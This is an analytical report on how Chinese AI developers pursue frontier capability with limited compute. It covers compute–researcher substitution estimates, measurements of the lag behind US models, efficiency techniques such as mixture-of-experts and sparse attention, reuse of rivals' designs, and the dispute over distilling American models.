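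A developer that learns more slowly has to release new models less often or accept smaller improvements. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese laboratories were pursuing growth with limited compute, described a slowdown in new models in November. Several companies had turned to applications and other software built around their models. DeepSeek had begun limiting how much people could use its chatbot two days before the article appeared. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain the slowdown, but so could user demand that left too few chips for the final runs.

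### How far researchers can make up for missing compute

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is right that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

 The available evidence comes from old research papers, company accounts and economic models, and it points in different directions.

Barnett's catalogue suggests that developing new ideas takes few chips, but the number needed was rising. The number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, or some 400 B300-equivalents. Even the developer with 35,000 could run dozens of such projects at once if it had no other use for its chips. Testing the results at scale could take much more computing power.

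Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Computation has become much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu expressed this as

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 if compute and staff replace each other easily and close to 0 if each is useless without the other. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all.

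This equation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the leading models, so their second version counts how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company can run. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

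The value of σ makes a large difference. Suppose a developer loses nine tenths of its research compute but keeps all its staff, and that compute and staff initially matter equally. If σ is 2.58, its research becomes 2.2 times slower, and it would need 2.5 times as many researchers to make up for the loss. If σ is 1, its research becomes 3.2 times slower, following the square-root rule that Parrack's estimate roughly matches, and it would need ten times as many researchers. If σ is 0, its research becomes 10 times slower, and no number of researchers would make up for the loss.

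Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu later found that experiments cost three to nine times as much as final runs. The error would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it has probably changed a good deal, as it did for the Olmo models. The problem is worse for the second version, because the assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year.

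*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds in research, with σ equal to 1. At those values, a tenfold loss of compute would make research 4.6 times slower, and the developer would need a hundred times as many researchers to compensate. AI systems could in principle do the work of the extra researchers, but they also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding work grew a hundredfold in six months. A developer short of chips would have to take them from its experiments to run its automated researchers.

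Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing estimates of substitution between compute and staff inconclusive. They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether scarcity leads to better choices

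These estimates assume that researchers' skill stays the same, but a team with few chips may learn to choose its experiments more carefully. Barnett expected that researchers with little compute would run smaller trials and stop unpromising ones sooner. Huxiu reports that several Chinese laboratories adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20 per cent.

That rule also saves compute on testing. Results vary by chance between runs, so detecting a 5 per cent improvement takes about 16 times as many runs as detecting a 20 per cent one. But the rule would reject five improvements of 10 per cent each, which together would raise efficiency by about 60 per cent if they combined fully.

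Huxiu also says that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as the usual relationship between compute and performance predicts. The calculation is based on China having an eighth of American compute but models only six to eight months behind. Better choice of experiments, copying from other developers, or a decision to reserve compute for the final training run may explain some of this. If a Chinese company uses as much compute on its flagship model as an American rival but runs fewer experiments, the model will look surprisingly good for China's total compute even if the company's methods are no more efficient.

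An experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests how much compute better research choices could save. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, allowing 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. The participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). If scarcity gave Chinese researchers an equally large advantage over American ones, that advantage would make up for a good part of a 3.5-fold shortage but much less of a tenfold one.

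The advantage might also be smaller in a real laboratory, because the problems came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also did not test whether scarcity improves judgement, since everyone had the same budget. If American developers use equally good AI systems to choose their experiments, both sides gain and the ratio between them stays the same.

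If Chinese developers chose so well that they needed far fewer experiments, one might expect final runs to take up more of their research compute. Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern, but their reason was that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip some experiments. As expected, MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not clearly do so. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute, and almost nine tenths of that still went to experiments.

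## What algorithmic efficiency saves, and for whom

Better methods can let a developer with few chips build as good a model as a developer with many. How much computing power those methods need to save depends on how far behind China's best models are. Estimates from late 2026 range from about two to nine months.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

One of the shortest estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model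 by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

The length of the lag depends on which date is used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next release. Customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and using that date gives a lag of about 52 days. Raschka also pointed out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

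Gaps in points can change even faster. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, when the leading model scored 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models explain at least some of the change, though Artificial Analysis also sometimes revises the tests in that index.

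Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Using it, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Researchers also have to choose how to turn scores into a lag in months, because a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. As scaling01 explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, they can count from the next American model above it, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5.

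The trend line can give yet another estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points it found between open and closed models in 2026 would equal about seven months, but Epoch AI put the lag at four months. The two estimates can differ because a new American model may open a large gap in points as soon as it is released, while the model it replaced is only a few months old.

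Estimates for cybersecurity are mostly longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, examined the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also tested whether the models could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

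The institutes did not convert this into months, but Chris McGuire did in an interview, CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimating a lag of about six months in cybersecurity and six to eight overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in cybersecurity for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was larger on its longer tasks than on narrow ones, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well.

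Tuning to benchmarks could explain part of the difference between these estimates. When a test's questions are public, a developer can train on similar problems and release whichever version of the model scores best. The score then rises more than the model's general ability does. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight with secret questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. American developers can tune to public tests too, so the comparison suggests that makers of open models do it more, or that the private tests happen to cover skills in which American models are stronger. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a test that few developers are likely to have prepared for.

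Old tests can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Once the leading model answers nearly every question correctly, its later progress no longer shows in its score, so weaker models appear to catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore compared models on a different set of tests for each period. In one period, DeepSeek-V3 had a composite score of 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was by then seven months old. A small percentage gap can still represent many months of work if scores rise slowly. This applies to the 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described as near parity.

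The estimates of up to nine months are less well supported. Freedom Frequency published Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months without a method, and Ahmed's nine months is a forecast of how far Chinese models may fall behind. Most of the measurements would fit a small remaining gap of about three months on well-known benchmarks and six months or more on unfamiliar or long tasks.

### Why a large gap in chips can mean a lag of months

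Researchers often combine hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of computation, relative to some baseline. A new method that reaches the same score with half the computation doubles efficiency, so the developer can train as if it had twice as many chips.

The gap in effective compute between two countries is the ratio of their physical compute multiplied by the ratio of their algorithmic efficiency. If American developers have 100 units of physical compute and Chinese developers have 10, and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, they have 200 and 20 units of effective compute, which is still a ratio of ten to one. An efficiency gain changes this ratio only while one side has it and the other does not.

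Even with equal efficiency, a tenfold gap does not put the follower many years behind, because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, which are roughly their long-run rates. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was

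ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

earlier, or about 11 months. Parrack's gap of 3.5 to 1 corresponds to six months. This accounts for much of the apparent puzzle of short lags despite large differences in hardware.

The calculation also shows how much extra efficiency Chinese developers would need. A lag of four months corresponds to an effective gap of 2.3 to 1, and a lag of seven months to 4.3 to 1. If the physical gap in training compute is 10 to 1, Chinese developers must be getting 2.3 to 4.4 times as much from each unit of compute. If the physical gap is 3.5 to 1, they need little or no advantage.

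Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used in training allow a rough check. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute, in FLOP | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
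| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. If efficiency everywhere grew threefold a year, general progress over those months would account for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of nearly 7 would reflect Moonshot's own methods, distillation, tuning to benchmarks, and errors in the estimate for GPT-5. Any single comparison can mislead, since Grok 4 supposedly took more than 80 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

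None of these figures includes the experiments that came before the final run.

### How the main savings work

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses every parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides most of the parameters in each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, so the rest do no computation for that token.

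DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as many, but it would also have been better, so this figure overstates the saving. A fair comparison measures how much computation two designs need to predict text equally well. Moonshot made this comparison in its technical report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) for models with different ratios of total experts to active ones. A ratio of 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than a ratio of 8, but only 1.15 times less than a ratio of 32, so the savings shrink as the ratio rises.

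Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic but more memory and faster links between chips. Experts that a token doesn't use still take up memory, and the chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. Needing less arithmetic helps China, whose disadvantage is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, but high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

Changes to attention offer a different saving, in memory. When a model writes an answer, it stores some numbers for each earlier token so that it does not have to calculate them again. This store, called the cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's compressed attention stores a short summary of those numbers for each token instead. DeepSeek reported in May 2024 that DeepSeek-V2's cache was 93 per cent smaller than that of an earlier dense model, and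 that the same hardware could produce text up to 5.76 times as fast with the new model.

Compression leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. In full attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 8 billion comparisons for a text of 128,000 tokens. In sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in an experimental version of V3.2, the model first scores the earlier tokens roughly, then fully compares each token with only the 2,048 that score highest. This takes about 260 million full comparisons, 31 times fewer, but the rough scoring still covers every pair. Z.ai adopted the method for GLM-5 (February 2026) and reported that it reduced attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

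Moonshot went further with Kimi Delta Attention. Most layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache, and updating it after each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Because such a summary loses detail, every fourth layer still uses full attention.

Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to move. But rounding errors can build up over a long training run, and very small numbers can turn into zero. To limit these problems in V3, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so that each block made good use of the few available digits, and added up results at higher precision. In its tests, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training.

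If developers learn to train well with 4-bit numbers, owners of Nvidia's newest chips will benefit most, so the two countries will not gain equally. Nvidia's B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic and almost seven times as fast in 4-bit.

Reinforcement learning became cheaper when DeepSeek removed one of the models it had required. In the older standard method, a second model called a critic, usually as large as the one in training, predicts how well each answer will do. The training then strengthens answers that do better than predicted. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, dates from February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the average score of the group replaces the critic's prediction:

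advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6, and training adjusts the parameters accordingly. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

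GRPO does not use a critic, so the developer trains half as many parameters. The saving on the whole process is smaller, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, and GRPO needs several for each problem.

Developers have published measurements for many of these changes, and each compares a new design with an older one of their own.

| Work | Change | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
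| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Attention that is both compressed and sparse | 73% less computation per token and 90% less cache than V3.2, for texts of a million tokens |
| Moonshot's attention residuals, March 2026 | Each layer selects which earlier layers to draw on | Equal to 1.25 times as much training compute |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Sparse attention | 1.5 to 2 times less attention computation on long texts |
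| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Fixed-size summaries in three of four layers | Up to 75% less cache and 6 times faster writing, at a million tokens |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Ratio of total to active experts raised from 8 to 48 | 1.69 times less training compute |
| Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters | About half the training compute |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Mixture of experts and compressed attention | 42.5% lower training cost than a dense model |

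The newest models combine several of these. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, to Kimi Delta Attention, attention residuals, a new mixture-of-experts design and an improved optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters). Moonshot was answering accusations that it had relied on distillation, so it had reason to stress its own inventions. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in November that, according to Z.ai, a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. This difference in size does not translate directly into a saving in computation, which depends on how many parameters are active for each token.

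Neither company has substituted efficiency for scale. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro, which brought Moonshot so close to the leaders, differs from K3 mainly in its later training, which used substantially more computation (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Developers' own measurements can also be too favourable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), an independent team at Stanford compared Muon and similar optimisers with an older method tuned with equal care. The speed-up was about 1.4 times for models of 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion, whereas Moonshot had reported a factor of two.

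One also cannot simply multiply the savings from different methods. If attention takes 30 per cent of the computation in a training run, halving that computation saves only 15 per cent of the total. Savings that apply to the whole run combine better. Multiplying Moonshot's figures for its optimiser, experts and attention residuals, taken at face value, by a factor of two for 8-bit arithmetic gives a combined saving of about 8.5 times. That would nearly offset the tenfold gap in hardware, but only against a rival that uses none of these methods.

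### Whether Chinese developers gain more than American ones

American developers also use these efficiency methods. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a mixture of experts that stores most of its parameters in 4-bit form. Chinese companies publish so much of their work that anyone can adopt a good idea within months. The leading American companies keep most of theirs secret, so some of what looks like Chinese innovation may be the rediscovery of methods that American laboratories already use, and outsiders cannot tell.

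In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. The previous year, Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Ho considered three ways the smaller companies might become more efficient: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, he asked whether it would help them much more than it would help the leaders.

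He doubted that they could out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high.

Copying helps both sides, since the leaders also read the smaller companies' papers. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. Ho thought distillation was the most useful of the three for the followers and could reduce their need for compute severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

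Overall, he concluded that efficiency probably does not make up for a tenfold gap. The lags measured since then are consistent with that conclusion, because a lag of four to seven months would require Chinese developers to be only two to four times as efficient.

Ho acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Much of it comes from small sets of benchmarks, and he thought that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn his conclusion. He guessed that the performance gap had stayed fairly constant because the gap in total compute had not changed much either. But he lacked the data to confirm this, and the best models on each side were not always the ones with the most training compute.

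Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), called it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their makers have for training and research. He thought that makers of open models were very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models were more robust in general use than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, the usual benchmarks miss part of the lead that closed models get from more compute.

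If the hardware gap widens, as Wang and Ho both think likely in the near term, the lag should grow too. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, each doubling of the hardware gap adds a little over three months to the lag, unless Chinese developers also become more efficient. Another reason to expect the lag to grow is that the leaders can run more copies of better AI systems to speed up their own research. Ho expected this to matter much more within a few years.

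Measures of the current gap between Chinese and American models do not show how much of Chinese efficiency is home-grown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese companies owe to domestic chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distillation. If the leading country slowed down, a country that depended on its models would slow down too, while one that was equally far behind but did not depend on them would catch up.

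### Whether efficiency gains grow with scale

The calculations so far assume that a method saves everyone the same proportion of computation, but some methods save more on large training runs. If efficiency is proportional to C^β, where C is the amount of computation, then effective compute is proportional to C^(1+β), and an R-fold gap in physical compute becomes an R^(1+β)-fold gap in effective compute. A tenfold gap becomes 12.6 to 1 if β is 0.1, and 7.9 to 1 if β is −0.1, meaning that the method helps small runs more.

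There is good evidence that the largest past gain in algorithmic efficiency favoured big developers. Earlier research had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, and only at the scale of the largest models. Most of it came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which saves more as training runs get larger. They estimated that innovations that do not depend on scale improved efficiency less than 100-fold in total. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

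This matters less for China than it might seem, because Chinese developers already use the transformer and their flagship training runs are far larger than those where its advantage was small. They would fall further behind only if newer methods also worked better at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found little sign of that in most of the other innovations they tested. In the Stanford results, the savings from optimisers instead shrink as models grow.

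Gundlach also wrote, with Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, the best-known argument that small developers will catch up, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). It starts from the observation that more computation brings smaller and smaller improvements in how well a model predicts text. Researchers describe this with an equation of the form

L = L₀ + a·C^(−α),

where L is the model's average prediction error, L₀ is the part that no amount of training can remove, C is effective compute, and a and α are constants. If one developer has R times as much compute as another with C, the difference between their errors is

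a·C^(−α)·(1 − R^(−α)).

As C grows, this difference shrinks towards zero, even if R stays the same or grows, because the expression in brackets cannot exceed 1.

If α is 0.15, which is realistic for language models, a developer with ten times as much compute as another starts with 71% of the smaller developer's removable error, a lead of 29%. After both have increased their effective compute a thousandfold, the lead is only 10% of the smaller developer's original removable error. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concluded that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability.

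The argument is compatible with a constant lag in months. In the example, the smaller developer still needs ten times as much compute to match the larger one, which takes 11 months to get if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. But the difference in quality between their models changes. The disagreement is therefore about whether small differences in prediction error continue to matter.

Small differences between models may matter a great deal on long tasks. If one model completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 99.5 per cent, users will hardly notice the difference in a short conversation. In a task of 500 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the first succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent. The British institute's finding that open-weight models are further behind on longer cyber tasks is consistent with this. The equation also covers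 only the prediction of a fixed body of text. Leading developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, where returns may not diminish in the same way.

An earlier paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explains how efficiency gains can help small developers without removing the leaders' advantage. If a certain level of capability takes 10²⁶ operations and efficiency then triples, every developer that can run about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations can reach that level. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A leader that still uses 10²⁶ operations gets a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁶, which they call the performance effect.

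Efficiency therefore increases the number of competent developers a country can support more than the number near the frontier. A company with a fixed stock of chips can eventually build a model as good as GPT-4, and many have. To stay within months of the leaders, it must also keep adding compute roughly as fast as they do, or find efficiency gains that the leaders lack.

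## How copying and open publication keep many developers in the field

A company with few chips can stay closer to the leaders if someone else has already done much of the research. Experiments use most of a developer's research compute, and a company that can read another's results can skip some of those experiments.

Suppose ten companies each spend nine units of compute on experiments and one on a final training run. If they work in secret, they need 100 units. If they divide one set of experiments among themselves and publish all the results, they need nine units for the experiments and ten for the final runs, or 19 in total. The ten companies could then operate in a country with a fifth of the compute.

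Real companies save much less than this because they keep some results to themselves and have to check that a published method works with their own model and data. Z.ai still spent about seven times as much on experiments as on final runs in the year to June 2025, although Chinese developers were already publishing a great deal.

The saving also depends on what a rival publishes. A company that reads about a new architecture can skip the designs that failed, but it still has to train its own model. If the rival publishes its model's parameters, the company can download them and skip pretraining.

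### Building on a rival's design

Z.ai saved computing power by adding DeepSeek's sparse attention to a nearly finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. According to Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), the model already used DeepSeek's compressed attention, and Z.ai converted it in two stages, as DeepSeek had done. In the first stage, the component that picks out relevant tokens is trained while the model still uses full attention. In the second, the model switches to sparse attention and continues training.

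Z.ai used 20 billion tokens for the second stage, while DeepSeek used 943.7 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 4.4 × 10²¹ operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in three or four hours, but would need about a week for 943.7 billion tokens. Z.ai then gave the converted model and the original the same further training, and the two performed equally well on benchmarks. Neither token count includes training on any designs that DeepSeek tried and rejected earlier.

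Z.ai later reduced the computation needed for the rough scoring of earlier tokens. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), a paper on the same technique, GLM-5.2 uses one shared scoring component for every four sparse-attention layers. This should cut the computation for scoring to about a quarter.

Moonshot also built on DeepSeek's work. Its technical report on Kimi K2 described the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and its router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, while Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and picks eight of 384. Since DeepSeek had already shown that such a model trains well, Moonshot could use its own experiments to find out how many experts to add.

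Companies also share methods for serving users. Moonshot published a system called Mooncake, in which some chips process users' questions and others generate the answers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how StepFun, another Chinese developer, extended the idea by separating attention from the model's other calculations.

Some companies build on a rival's finished model. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was a small one from ByteDance that writes captions for videos. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that ByteDance made it by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so developers evidently reuse each other's models for convenience as well as because they lack chips.

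### What distillation saves

A developer can also learn from a rival that publishes nothing, as long as the rival lets customers use its model. In distillation, the developer collects many answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to reproduce them. Researchers first used the term for a method that also trains the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Customers usually see only the text, but training on the text alone is still useful.

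Distillation saves the most computing power on problems that the student model can hardly ever solve by itself. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and writes eight answers during reinforcement learning, there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight are wrong and it learns nothing. A teacher's solution gives the student something to imitate at every step. That solution is also computed on the teacher's chips, which helps a developer that has few of its own.

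DeepSeek tested the method by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compared their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
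| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on every test. It uses almost as many parameters per token as R1 but has no inactive experts to store, so it needs only about a twentieth of the memory. The smallest student still did well on MATH but solved far fewer of the AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four possible answers, it scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the small models kept.

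The estimated savings vary just as much between tests. Epoch AI's Anson Ho found that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. He therefore looked for evidence from a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of several improvements, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models are clearly worse at recalling facts, however.

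Ho's estimate of a severalfold saving is based on this patchy evidence. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, are enough to distil R1.

A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning, especially for long tasks. If it makes a mistake that its teacher would not have made, it may end up in a situation that none of the teacher's answers covered. The developer has to train it to recover from its own mistakes, which requires chips and a large collection of tasks that a program can check. Distillation can make the student good enough that some of its attempts succeed, so that reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce.

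That second step was cheap at first. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the training that turned V3 into R1. Developers have since put much more compute into this step, so those who rely on distillation now have more work left to do than they did in early 2025.

### The dispute over distillation from American models

Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a cheaper version of its own model, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled its Claude models without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer). TechInformed reported that OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee the same month, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work.

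After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also alleged that the company had carried out large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot also credited its own innovations.

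Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
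| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime but gave no counts for them. The totals are a poor way to compare companies because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The increase since February could partly reflect better detection.

China's commerce ministry, like its foreign ministry, rejected the American government's accusations, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

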